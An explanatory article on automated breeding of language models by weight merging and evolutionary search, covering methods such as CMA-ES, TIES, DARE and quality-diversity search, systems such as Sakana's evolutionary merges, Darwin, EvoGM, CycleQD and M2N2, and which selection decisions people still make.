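# Automated breeding of AI models without a human selector

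## What is a model-breeding loop, and where do people choose in it?

Model breeding means making new AI models out of existing ones, keeping the results that do well by some measure, and starting the next round from those. Plant and animal breeders work the same way, and people who make models have borrowed their terms, such as parent, sibling and family tree. Until recently, people made nearly all the decisions, from which models to combine to which results to publish. Software now makes some of these decisions. Search programs look for good combinations, and agents (language models that run in a loop with tools to write code, start training jobs and upload files) train new models unattended.

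### How one model comes from another

A trained language model consists mostly of its weights, which are billions of numbers, arranged in large grids, that determine how it behaves. Copying the weights therefore copies the model. Anyone may download and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and usually publish the altered version. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists the families that researchers commonly build on, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Most variants end up on the Hub, the public site of the company Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports 1.86 million models there, and *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) reports that the number had passed three million by 2026.

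Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples to improve it at something specific, such as coding or Japanese. The child model starts with its parent's weights and ends with slightly different ones.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, and in its simplest form it needs no data and no further training. The Hub user bigattichouse, in *QwenMix-3.7*, took two Qwen models of 27 billion weights each, versions 3.6 and 3.8, and moved nearly every weight to the midpoint between them:

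W = A + t(B − A), with t = 0.5,

where A and B are the parents' weights. There was one correction. The average of two rows of numbers that point in somewhat different directions is shorter than the rows it came from, so the script stretched each row back to the average length of its parents' rows. The whole run took 33.5 minutes. On the single prompt that bigattichouse tried, a question about *The Little Prince*, the older parent used 897 tokens (word fragments) to reach its answer, the newer one 122, and the child 233.

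Averaging of this kind works best when the parents are close relatives. The order of the units inside a network's layer is arbitrary, so two separately trained networks can compute the same thing with their units in different places, and averaging them then blends unrelated units. Models fine-tuned from a common base keep the base's order. Song and Zheng also show that the loss of the averaged model (its error on the training objective) exceeds the mean of the parents' losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parents' weights and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. This bound shrinks as the parents' weights get closer. Even closely related parents can conflict when both fine-tunes changed the same region of the grid, which NVIDIA's *An Introduction to Model Merging for LLMs* calls interference.

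Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It doesn't use the teacher's weights, so the teacher can be a closed model that only its maker can download. Distillation also makes a model's ancestry harder to define. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it was made by training, merging or quantizing another model's weights (quantizing means storing them at lower precision). By that rule, a distilled student isn't derived from its teacher, even if it has learned many of the teacher's behaviors.

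### Variation, heredity and selection

Evolution by selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some of the differences affect which individuals leave offspring. In model breeding, variation comes from new training data, changed training settings or different merge proportions. Heredity comes from copying weights, which is accurate enough to pass on faults. In *Viking Qwen3.6 27B*, nbeerbower describes a merge with one parent reconstructed from a compressed file and warns users that the merge inherits any error the reconstruction introduced. Selection is whatever determines which variants survive and become parents.

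Gilestro, a biologist, matches these parts to population genetics. Merging corresponds to sexual recombination, and testing models against a verifier corresponds to selection on a fitness function. He calls whoever runs the population its operator, which may be a laboratory, a company or an automated pipeline. The same mathematics applies to all three, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether a person is choosing.

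Models can also change across generations without selection. If each model learns only from n samples of its predecessor's output, the expected diversity after t generations in Gilestro's mathematical model is H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ. Diversity here is the chance that two randomly drawn items differ, and H₀ is its starting value. With n = 200, half the diversity is gone after about 140 generations, although nothing favoured one item over another. Biologists call this random loss genetic drift, and rare surnames disappear from small villages in the same way.

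The comparison with biology is weakest on variation. Mutations in living things arise whether or not they are useful, whereas developers usually fine-tune a model for a purpose. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more, on average, than they resemble the parent. They take this as a sign that mutations are fast and tend in consistent directions, for instance towards permissive licences and English-only support. The "genes" in their comparison were the descriptive tags and documentation that accompany each model, so the finding probably reflects how people package models more than how the models behave. Still, if developers create variants with a purpose in mind, they do some of the selecting before the variants exist.

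Records of a model's ancestry can also be incomplete. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree as a pretrained root plus descendants that each have exactly one parent, but a merged model has more than one. The Hub's records are based on tags in each model's metadata, and they list QwenMix-3.7, which has two parents, as a fine-tune of only the older one.

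### The seven decisions

Each turn of a breeding loop depends on seven decisions:

1. Set the goal: what the new model should be good at, and for whom.
2. Pay for the computing.
3. Propose a variant, by choosing the parents and either the training data or the merge recipe (the settings that say which parts of which parents go in, and in what proportion).
4. Build it.
5. Score it, and keep or discard it.
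6. Publish it.
7. Adopt it, either as a tool or as a parent of further models.

A loop is closed when no person makes any decision between one generation and the next. A person may still have set the goal and paid the bill at the start, since those decisions don't have to be repeated for each generation.

Qwopus-GLM-18B, a merge that the hobbyist Kyle Hessling put on the Hub in April 2026, is an example with people at every step. Another user, botp, republished it as *Qwopus GLM 18B Merged GGUF* with its documentation, which records most of the choices.

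The goal came from other hobbyists. A user called Jackrong had released popular models with 9 billion and 27 billion weights, and people wanted something in between that would run on a graphics card with 12 to 16 GB of memory. Hessling chose two of Jackrong's 9-billion-weight fine-tunes of the same Qwen base as parents, one distilled from Anthropic's Opus and the other from the Chinese model GLM-5.1. He proposed stacking all 32 layers of one on top of all 32 layers of the other, which hobbyists call a frankenmerge, instead of averaging the two. The project took about 14 hours of computing on a single RTX 5090, a consumer card.

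Building it took some improvisation. The usual tool is MergeKit, a free library which, according to Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, in *Arcee’s MergeKit*, has helped people merge thousands of models. It couldn't handle this Qwen architecture, so Hessling used a custom script. The raw result sometimes produced garbled code, which he put down to the seam between the two stacks, and he repaired it with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Jackrong's data. (Parts of the documentation still state that no additional training took place, presumably left over from before the repair.)

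The raw merge then passed 39 tests in a suite of 44, and the repaired one passed 40. A newer and much larger Qwen model passed 38. The Opus-distilled parent passed 41, and was smaller than the merge (5.3 GB against 9.2 GB) and nearly twice as fast. A difference of one test is too small to mean much, but the totals give no reason to think the child improved on its parent. Hessling kept it anyway. It filled the gap in size, it passed 62 of 63 checks on a separate set of web-page tasks, and he described it as a fun weekend project. He published only the repaired version.

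Hessling did not control the seventh decision. A listing on Hugging Face showed 47,100 downloads and 111 likes for the model. There is a copy by botp and a smaller 3-bit conversion by the user cnfusion. A later merge by Hessling has itself become a parent in a recipe on the site of FriendliAI, a company that hosts models.

### Keeping a model and adopting one

Hessling's choice of the repaired merge over the raw one is an example of candidate selection, which means deciding which variants survive within one project. The downloaders and copiers took part in adoption, the process by which people across the wider ecosystem choose which published models to use and build on. Candidate selection usually has one owner and a score, while adoption involves thousands of people who want different things and need not agree on a score.

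The Viking merge went up on the Hub before anyone had generated a sentence with it, so any filtering had to come from adopters. Publishing a model also does not guarantee that others will build on it. Laufer and colleagues describe the family tree of an IBM Granite model with 18 direct children, only two of which had children of their own. By contrast, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* describes a model that dnhkng made in a basement by duplicating seven middle layers of a Qwen model without changing any weights. The model reached first place on the leaderboard, and in 2026 the top four models there were its descendants.

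Automating candidate selection does little to automate the decision about whether a model spreads. A developer can already use a script to build a thousand variants and keep the best scorer, but people may still be the only ones deciding whether that model spreads.

### Picking winners and writing the rule

A person can select candidates by looking at the results and deciding, as Hessling did, or by writing down a selection criterion, a score or rule for keeping and discarding variants, and letting software apply it. Much ordinary development already works the second way. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes the common practice of fine-tuning a model several times with different settings and keeping whichever run scores best on held-out data, which doesn't require anyone to examine the other runs.

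This is still human selection, because whoever writes the rule has made the decision in advance, even if the program then runs all night unattended. Given Hessling's scores, a program set to keep the model with the highest total on the 44 tests would have discarded his merge and kept the parent. Given the same scores, a program set to keep the highest total among models between 8 and 16 GB would have kept the merge, since the parent is too small to qualify and the larger Qwen model is too big.

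A person who writes a selection rule is still choosing, even if they can't foresee what will win under it. After enough rounds, the winner may be something they would never have picked by hand, which weakens their control. Similarly, breeders who selected dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, but pugs are still a product of artificial selection. It is harder to say whether a person is choosing when software also writes the criterion, or when the effective criterion is something like popularity that no one person set. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, where people set the criterion and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, where selection arises from an open environment.

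### Earlier automation, and what open weights added

Software has applied such rules since the 1960s, in evolutionary algorithms. A program makes altered copies of candidate solutions, scores each with a fitness function (the field's name for the selection criterion), and copies the best ones again. In the late 2010s, researchers at Google and elsewhere used similar loops to design neural networks, a method called neural architecture search. A program proposed a design, trained it, and used its score to decide what to propose next. Population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, trained many networks side by side. The program periodically replaced a weak network's weights with those of a stronger one and slightly changed its training settings.

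So software was already proposing, building and scoring variants before most people had heard of language models. These systems lacked a supply of parents from outside. A laboratory typically grew its population from scratch, paid for all of the training, and mostly kept the results to itself. Open weights supplied ready-made parents that anyone could copy, and somebody else had already paid for the expensive part of the work. Crisostomi notes that people can merge such models on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics card, and says direct merges make up roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Once parents were free and a new child took minutes to make, the slow part of the loop was the person choosing the recipe, and evolutionary search was an obvious candidate to take over that job.

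## How does software search for good merges of existing models?

A merge recipe may have many settings or only one. A program can change the settings, build the merge, score it and try again, without an explanation of why some settings work better. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much the settings affect the result, which varies greatly between pairs of parent models.

### What a recipe controls

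The simplest recipe, the midpoint average behind QwenMix-3.7, treats every weight alike. Most search programs describe the parents slightly differently, by their task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the base model it came from. If fine-tuning on maths moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.70, the entry for that weight in the task vector is +0.20. With ΔA and ΔB as the task vectors of two parents, the merge is

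child = base + (1 − r)·ΔA + r·ΔB,

where r is parent B's share. Suppose parent B moved the same weight down from 0.50 to 0.40, an entry of −0.10. With r = 0.25, the child's weight is 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × (−0.10) = 0.625. The program repeats this for billions of weights. It can use one r throughout or a different one for each layer.

If the two shares add up to one, this gives the same child as averaging the parents directly. Task vectors become useful when the shares don't add up to one, or when the program edits each parent's changes before combining them.

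Spherical interpolation (SLERP) avoids the shrinkage that bigattichouse corrected by hand. If two vectors of length 1 point 60 degrees apart, their average has a length of about 0.87. SLERP follows the arc between them instead of the straight line, so the length stays at 1. It merges two models at a time.

TIES and DARE reduce interference between the parents' changes. TIES first trims each task vector by setting its smallest changes to zero. Then, for each weight, it checks whether the positive or negative changes have the larger total size, and averages only the changes with that sign. If three parents changed a weight by +0.30, +0.10 and −0.25, the plain average is +0.05, which is close to no change. TIES uses only the two positive changes and gets +0.20. DARE deletes a random fraction p of each parent's changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so that the expected total stays the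 same. It relies on fine-tuning changes being highly redundant. People often combine the two methods as DARE-TIES, which gives every parent two settings, its share and its density (the fraction of its changes that are kept).

### Sampling, scoring and moving

Ordinary training uses calculus to work out how to adjust each weight. That method doesn't work on a count of correct answers, so a search program can only try settings and measure the results.

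In this example with invented scores, r in the formula above is unknown and each child model takes a test of 100 questions. The program builds three children, at r = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and they get 58, 64 and 49 questions right. It drops the worst and centres the next generation at 0.4, which is two thirds of the better value (0.5) plus one third of the other (0.2). Then it draws three new values at random around 0.4, less spread out than before, such as 0.31, 0.38 and 0.47. These children score 63, 68 and 66, and the same rule moves the centre to 0.41. After a few more rounds, the new values are close together and the program stops. It has found that parent B should supply about 40% of the mixture, but the search doesn't explain why.

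When a merge has several settings, the usual method is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud with one dimension per setting, scores them, and moves the centre of the cloud to a weighted average of the best. If the good candidates tended to combine a high share of one parent with a low share of another, the cloud also stretches in that direction, and later draws vary the two settings together. The cloud widens when successive moves point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, not the size of the gaps between their scores.

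Song and Zheng describe evolutionary algorithms as the dominant way to search for merge settings. The main alternative they discuss, Bayesian optimization, uses a statistical model of the scores so far to choose which settings to try next. It works well for finely adjusting a few shares, but poorly when the search must also determine which layers to use and in what order.

### A Japanese model that can do maths

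The method comes from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. Sakana AI (2024) reports that its researchers first tried to merge Japanese language models with maths models by hand, but failed to find good recipes. They then used CMA-ES to search for them.

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) used three parent models, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion weights. One was a Japanese model, and the other two, WizardMath and Abel, specialized in maths in English. The final test was 250 school-level maths word problems in Japanese. An answer counted only if its last number was right and its reasoning was in Japanese. The researchers chose between candidates using 1,069 other problems, which they had translated, so the final test played no part in selection. They had first tried problems from the same benchmark's training set, but the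 scores were useless because the maths models had already trained on those problems.

The first search covered the weights, using DARE-TIES with one share and one density per parent, for six settings in total. The paper's formula for population size, 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ for n settings, gives nine candidates per generation. The search tried 1,000 candidates over about 111 generations. Each candidate answered all 1,069 problems, so the program marked more than a million answers.

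A second search kept the weights fixed and looked for a path through the layers. Hessling's frankenmerge ran through all of one parent and then all of the other. Here the program could skip layers, repeat them and switch between parents. With 64 layers available and 60 steps, there are about 10¹⁰⁹ possible paths. The researchers reduced this number by listing all the layers in order three times and giving each of the 192 positions an on/off switch, which still leaves 2¹⁹² combinations. The program also searched for scaling factors to apply wherever the path jumped, because a layer works badly on input of an unfamiliar scale. The search ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates.

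| Model | Japanese maths, % correct | General Japanese, average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (parent) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (parent) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| DARE-TIES merge, no search | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Search over weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Search over layer path | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both searches | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The fourth and fifth rows best show the effect of the search, because they have the same parents and merging method and differ only in the settings. The search added 16.8 points, or 42 of the 250 problems. Other merges made without a search did far worse, with TIES alone scoring 4.4 and a standard frankenmerge scoring zero. The researchers also fine-tuned each parent on the same 1,069 problems, and the best result was 43.2.

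Most people would not have started with the recipe that won. The parents' shares added up to nearly two instead of one, so the child amplified the changes that fine-tuning had made to its parents. The program also kept an unusually large fraction of the Japanese model's changes. That model had been trained on about 100 billion tokens, far more than in an ordinary fine-tune, and Akiba and colleagues suggest that this made its changes harder to thin out.

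Running the layer search on top of the weight search raised the maths score by another eight problems. It also enlarged the model to 10 billion weights and lowered its score by 4.3 points on general Japanese, which the search wasn't scoring.

The jump from 30.0 to 52.0 drew on abilities the parent models already had. WizardMath scores 83.2 on the English version of the maths benchmark. In a repeat of the experiment with larger, 13-billion-weight models, the researchers looked at problems that a layer-path merge solved and its maths parent didn't. Sometimes the maths parent had reasoned correctly but in English, which counted as wrong under the rules. At other times it had misunderstood the Japanese or made a reasoning error. The merge mostly added the ability to work in Japanese. The search also found that one layer of the maths parent was hurting its performance. Deleting that layer, without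 any merging, raised the parent's score from 8% to 10%.

### Public tools and the cost of scoring

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in January 2025. Sakana AI reports that the method was by then available in MergeKit, the free library that couldn't handle Hessling's parent models, and in Optuna Hub, a collection of search tools. In MergeKit's evolutionary mode, the user supplies the models and a test, and CMA-ES searches for merge settings that score well on it.

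*Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible library built on MergeKit. It offers six merging methods and 19 search algorithms, compared with MergeKit's one search algorithm. Some of the algorithms handle several scores at once, such as one per language, and return a set of merged models with different trade-offs instead of a single best model. A user can pick models from the Hub, choose from more than 8,000 ready-made tests and start a search without writing code. The library needs existing fine-tuned models to merge, so it is little help for a language or subject that has none.

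The larger obstacle was the computation needed to score candidates. Averaging two models takes minutes, but the search then has to run every candidate through the whole test. In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimate that repeating Sakana's 1,000-candidate search on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, would take well over a month. They note that evolved merges were missing from the Open LLM Leaderboard, although ordinary merges were common there, and attribute this to the computation required.

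Their solution borrows from school examinations. Item response theory, which testing agencies use to compare candidates who sat different papers, gives each question a difficulty and each candidate a set of abilities. The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·γ + β)),

where γ stands for the candidate's abilities, α for the abilities the question calls on, and β for its difficulty. The program estimates α and β from public leaderboard results. It gives each parent the full test once, to find its γ. It then assumes that a child's abilities are a weighted mixture of its parents' abilities, so it only has to estimate the proportions, and a few questions are enough for that. The child's estimated score combines its real answers to those questions with the predicted chances for all the rest.

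On the Japanese maths task, this method used about 2% of the selection questions and cut the computation 50-fold. The resulting model clearly beat its parents and the merges made without a search, but scored lower than one selected on the full set of questions. The assumption about mixed abilities is also doubtful for bad merges, where interference can leave a child worse than either parent. Mencattini and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the search only needs to find good merges.

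With so few questions, a search might succeed by fitting quirks of the sample. As a check, the researchers merged an Italian model with itself and found no improvement. This result is only somewhat reassuring, because merging a model with itself gives the search very little to vary.

People who design search algorithms also need a lot of compute, because comparing two algorithms fairly means running each many times. *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization* (2025) offers substitutes for the real scoring step that let them run these comparisons with little compute.

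### Darwin Family

By 2026 the parent models were much stronger. *Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026), from the Seoul company VIDRAFT, describes a system that merges models of up to 35 billion weights. It takes the breeding vocabulary further than most, calling the parents the father and the mother, and the recipe, a set of 14 numbers, the genome.

Six of the numbers set the overall balance between the parents, a density for each parent, and separate balances for the embeddings (which turn words into numbers), the attention layers (which move information between words) and the feed-forward layers (which process that information). Six more set the balance in six successive blocks of the network. Another determines whether the merge uses DARE-TIES, SLERP or a blend of the two. The last, called trust, sets how much the system relies on a diagnosis it makes before the search begins.

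The diagnosis estimates how much each grid of weights matters in each parent. Half of the estimate comes from simple statistics of the numbers in the grid. The other half comes from running 123 short prompts through the model and measuring how differently it responds to reasoning, coding or Korean prompts than to everyday conversation. If a grid seems to matter more in the mother, the diagnosis recommends a larger share for her. The final share is

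r = τ·r(diagnosis) + (1 − τ)·r(genome),

where τ is the trust. Suppose the diagnosis recommends 0.8 for some grid and the genome has 0.4. With a trust of 0.556, the mother's share is 0.62. Because trust is part of the genome, the search decides how much to rely on the diagnosis.

The search has two phases. In the first, the program evolves 50 genomes for 20 generations, using a low-compute estimate of quality instead of building any models. In the second, it builds the most promising ones and tests them on reasoning benchmarks. For the main model, Darwin-27B-Opus, the process took about five hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics card. The father model was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, and the mother model was an open-weight model fine-tuned on reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

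On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the father scored 85.5%, the mother 86.2%, a simple average of the two 86.1%, and Darwin-27B-Opus 86.9%. The search therefore gained between one and two questions over the simple average, which requires no search, and slightly less over the mother.

Kim and colleagues averaged 30 runs, which removes most of the random variation in a model's answers but not the luck of which 198 questions are on the test. Another set of the same difficulty could easily move one model's score by two or three points. Closely related models tend to miss the same questions, so the differences between their scores are steadier, but a lead of one or two questions is still weak evidence of a better model. The second phase also picks its winner by benchmark score, and the top score in a group is usually partly due to luck. The other benchmarks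 don't add much evidence. Darwin beat the simple average by 2.9 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and by about 0.7 points on average across all nine tests, but it scored lower than its mother model on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

Darwin-27B-Opus ranked sixth of 1,252 models on the public GPQA leaderboard in April 2026. Nearly all of its performance came from its parent models. Scores at the top were so close that a sibling model, Darwin-31B-Opus, ranked eleventh with 85.9%.

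So the search for a recipe added 16.8 points for Sakana and less than one for Darwin, most likely because of differences between the parent models. Sakana's parents had different skills and the test required both, so the score depended heavily on the recipe. Darwin's two parents were both already good at the test and scored within a point of each other, so almost any sensible mixture would have done well. Kim and colleagues list this among their own failure cases, explaining that merging parents with similar abilities and similar mistakes mostly rearranges what both already have.

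Kim and colleagues also report an ablation, an experiment that disables one part of a system to see what it contributes. The full system, with its evolved trust value of 0.556, scored 86.9%. The score fell to 84.4% with trust fixed at zero, so that the merge did not use the diagnosis. It was 85.6% with trust fixed at one, so that the merge relied on the diagnosis entirely, and 86.0% at 0.7. They conclude that the diagnosis is a main source of the improvement.

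The experiment doesn't quite support that claim, because it changed the trust but kept the other 13 numbers, which the search had tuned to work with a trust of 0.556. Changing one setting in a tuned recipe usually makes it worse, whatever the setting does. All three altered versions scored below the simple average of the parents, which uses no diagnosis either. A fairer test would run the whole search again with the diagnosis switched off.

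More interestingly, in all three models whose genomes the paper lists (with 4, 27 and 31 billion weights), the search took most of the attention layers from the father and most of the feed-forward layers from the mother. The mother's share was 15% to 32% of the attention layers and 84% to 92% of the feed-forward layers. Three models from one laboratory are a small sample, but if this pattern holds for others, people could apply it without searching.

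Darwin models have also been merged to make new ones. Merging Darwin-4B-Opus with a model called DECKARD produced Darwin-4B-David, and merging David with a small Qwen model produced Darwin-4B-Genesis, a third generation. Kim and colleagues report a gain of 26.4 points for David and a GPQA score of 85.0%. That score uses the majority answer from eight attempts at each question, so part of the gain may come from the voting. Genesis, which is unusual in combining parts from two different kinds of network, scored about 60%, so the scores don't show steady improvement from one generation to the next.

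### EvoGM

CMA-ES draws its candidates at random from a probability distribution. *EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random draws with two small neural networks that learn from the search so far. Its merging recipe is simpler than Darwin's because it sets only one share for each parent model and uses no diagnosis.

The program keeps a record of every recipe it has tried and counts the top 30% as winners and the others as losers. It uses this record to train two networks. The first learns to turn a losing recipe into something like a winning one, and the second learns to turn it back. The second network is meant to stop the first from turning every recipe into the same one. The program then passes its current recipes through the first network, builds and scores the resulting models, adds them to the record and trains both networks again.

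EvoGM searched for merges of ten parents, each with 1.5 billion weights. It ran a separate search for each of eight tests and scored highest on five. On maths word problems, its child scored 43.4%, compared with 34.3% for CMA-ES and 32.5% for the best single parent. On graph problems, the figures were 53.7%, 44.5% and 37.6%. The parents had not been fine-tuned for these tests.

The advantage nearly disappears when one child has to do well on all eight tests. The paper gives averages of 0.380 for EvoGM and 0.375 for CMA-ES, but these include scores on the questions that the searches used for selection. On the held-out questions alone, the averages are about 0.355 and 0.349. No single child matched the roughly 0.373 that would come from picking the best of the ten parents separately for each test.

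The searches take little computing time. With parents of 8 billion weights, all eight searches together took less than six and a half hours on data-centre chips. EvoGM's average score with these parents was 0.603, while the best parent for each test averaged 0.600. Darwin and EvoGM used different parents and tests, so it isn't possible to tell from these numbers which method is better. With both methods, the gains are smaller when the parents are already good at the test.

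EvoGM also replaces its parent models with their best children every few iterations, whereas Sakana's search keeps the same three models and changes only the recipes for merging them. Replacing the parents doesn't help every search. When Jiang and colleagues added this step to a rival method, its average score fell from 0.402 to 0.343.

### Who made the decisions

In all of these projects, software proposed the recipes, built the children and scored them, but people decided nearly everything else. Akiba and colleagues chose their three parents by hand, which they say the method requires users to do. They also chose the test and the rule that answers must be in Japanese. Sakana AI released the evolved model, as EvoLLM-JP, partly because its researchers saw after the search that it was also good at general Japanese, which the search had never measured.

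VIDRAFT likewise chose the parents and benchmarks for Darwin and released the models under a permissive licence. By April 22, 2026, the models had more than 96,000 downloads, about two thirds of them from compressed versions that other people made and uploaded.

EvoGM comes closest to a closed loop, because no person decides which children become parents between rounds. But this holds only for the few rounds of a single run, and Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the ten original parents themselves.

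Software can pick the original parents too. Akiba and colleagues describe an experiment called Automerger, which repeatedly merged two random models from the top 20 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using a randomly chosen method. Some of the children did well enough to join the leaderboard, where they could become parents themselves. Akiba and colleagues expected the results to overfit the leaderboard's tests. They also tried adding unsuitable parents to their own search, such as a biomedical model and an Arabic one. With up to four of these, the Japanese maths score fell from 50.0 to between 46.8 and 48.4, and with eight it fell to 40.8. A program that chose parents carelessly would therefore produce worse models, but the search would correct many of its mistakes.

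### Why children depend on their parents

Merging alone can't recover a skill that both parents lack, as Kim and colleagues note about Darwin. Merged models also inherit their parents' faults. Akiba and colleagues found that some of their merged models gave incoherent answers, which they attributed to the parents' limitations.

Part of the reason is geometric. *Model Merging to Evolution* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the shares are positive and add up to one, a weighted merge always lies in the region between its parents, which is a line for two parents and a triangle for three. Shares that add up to more than one, like Sakana's, can take a child outside that region, but only in directions that the parents' task vectors already point. Breeding from the children doesn't remove this limit, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of the originals.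 EvoGM's later rounds may search better, but they still combine the same ten task vectors. TIES and DARE loosen the limit slightly by removing individual changes, but they don't add any that the parents lacked.

This limits the weights more strictly than the behaviour. A model whose weights lie between those of its two parents can do things that neither parent does, as the Japanese maths model did.

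To get out of the region altogether, Wang and colleagues add something closer to mutation. Their program, MERGEvolve, begins with a merge, makes ten copies with small random changes to the weights, scores them, and moves the model towards the changes that scored best. It does this ten times. The final model solved some of the questions that none of the ten original parents had answered correctly: 14% of them on ARC-Challenge, 6% on the reading test DROP and 2% on the competition maths test MATH.

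They take this as evidence of new abilities. The ARC-Challenge figure isn't good evidence, since most of those questions have four options and random guessing would get about a quarter right. DROP and MATH require the model to produce an answer, so guessing explains less there, but the numbers are also smaller. A parent that failed a question once might also have solved it on a second attempt.

The variety of the parent models made a clearer difference. MERGEvolve's results were on average 13.6% better with ten different parents than with ten copies of the best one. A search that keeps only its top scorer loses that variety. Sakana AI's later work, including the M2N2 system in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, evolves populations of models instead of a single recipe.

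## Can a breeding program keep a whole population and write its own tests?

A search that keeps only its top scorers tends to run out of useful parents. A merge usually lies between the models it came from, so each round of merging makes the models more alike, and dropping the low scorers speeds this up. Once the remaining models are nearly identical, merging them changes very little. By then the program may have discarded a mediocre model that was the only one with a particular ability.

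Sakana AI saw this happen with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which merges models that score well and drops the worst. In tests on small networks that read handwritten digits, merging helped for roughly the first 12,000 steps. After that, the algorithm fell behind a version that made random changes and never merged. On language models, its population converged on a single solution.

### A grid of specialists

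Quality-diversity search looks for a varied collection of good solutions rather than a single best one. A well-known version, MAP-Elites, sorts solutions into a grid. Suppose the goal is a model that codes well, and the grid's two axes are scores on database queries and operating-system tasks. Each cell holds one model, and a new model competes only with the model already in its cell. A weak coder that is unusually good with databases therefore doesn't have to beat the best coder to stay in the grid.

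Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) applied this to language models in *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 into three experts, one for each of these tasks. Their program, CycleQD, keeps three grids of 225 cells each. In each grid, scores on one task determine which model holds each cell, and scores on the other two are the axes. The grids take turns supplying parents for a total of 1,200 generations, and every child can enter all three. The researchers therefore don't have to decide how much each skill should count.

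CycleQD also mutates each child so that it can leave the region between its parents. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix of weights into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. CycleQD applies this to the child's task vector and multiplies each strength by a random number. This strengthens or weakens patterns that fine-tuning had already produced, whereas random noise would change every weight independently. At the end, CycleQD merges the best model from each grid into one.

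| Method | Coding | Databases | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database expert | 65.8 | 42.4 | 28.5 | 45.6 |
| One model fine-tuned on all the data | 67.3 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| Plain average of the experts | 72.9 | 24.7 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| CMA-ES | 69.3 | 41.2 | 30.2 | 46.9 |
| NSGA-II | 75.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |

CMA-ES and NSGA-II both searched for the best shares of the same three task vectors. NSGA-II, an older evolutionary algorithm that keeps a range of trade-offs between several scores, did 4.7 points better than CMA-ES, which is decent evidence for keeping different kinds of good model. The evidence for the rotating grids is weaker. Without mutation and with parents drawn at random, CycleQD averaged 49.4, below NSGA-II. Adding the mutation raised the average to 51.7, and favouring strong parents raised it to 52.4. Ordinary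 random noise lowered it to 48.5.

Keeping a diverse population doesn't help much if its members can't be merged. Kuroki and colleagues also merged six pairs of image models that outline objects. Three of the merged models kept more than 90% of their parents' performance. The other three all had a parent trained on leaves, and the worst kept only 62%.

Someone also has to choose the axes, and a bad choice preserves the wrong kind of diversity. In the digit tests, Sakana AI gave MAP-Elites one axis for accuracy on odd digits and one for even digits. The program then kept models that were bad at both, because the grid had a cell for them.

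### Competing for a limited reward

M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches), which Sakana AI released in August 2025, needs no axes. Each data point in the test has a fixed reward, and the models that get it right share that reward between them. Here is an example with three models and two questions:

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Plain score | Shared score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | wrong | 1 | 1/2 |
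| B | right | wrong | 1 | 1/2 |
| C | wrong | right | 1 | 1 |

The three models are tied on plain score. If the program had to drop one at random, it would have a one in three chance of losing C, the only model that can answer question 2. With shared scores, it drops A or B, which are interchangeable.

Now suppose that merging A and C produces a model D that answers both questions. Three models share question 1 and two share question 2, so D gets 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, C gets 1/2, and A and B get 1/3 each. Again, either A or B loses its place. If more models like D appear, C's share shrinks too, and eventually C loses its place. The rule therefore protects specialists only while few other models can do what they do.

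In general, the score of model i is the sum over data points j of

cⱼ · sᵢⱼ / zⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is the model's own score on the data point, zⱼ is the total score of the whole population on it, and cⱼ is the reward available (1 when answers are simply right or wrong).

M2N2 uses the same numbers to choose mates. It picks the first parent at random, favoring models with high shared scores. It then gives every possible partner an attraction score. This score counts only the data points where the partner does better than the first parent, with more weight on those that few models get right. If A is the first parent in the original trio, B has an attraction of 0 and C has 1.

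The third idea in M2N2 is to pick a random split point in the long list of weights. Earlier searches fixed the boundaries in advance, for instance by setting one mixing ratio per layer. In M2N2, a child might take 30% from one parent and 70% from the other before the split, and the reverse after it. Each generation can add another boundary, so a late descendant may consist of many segments.

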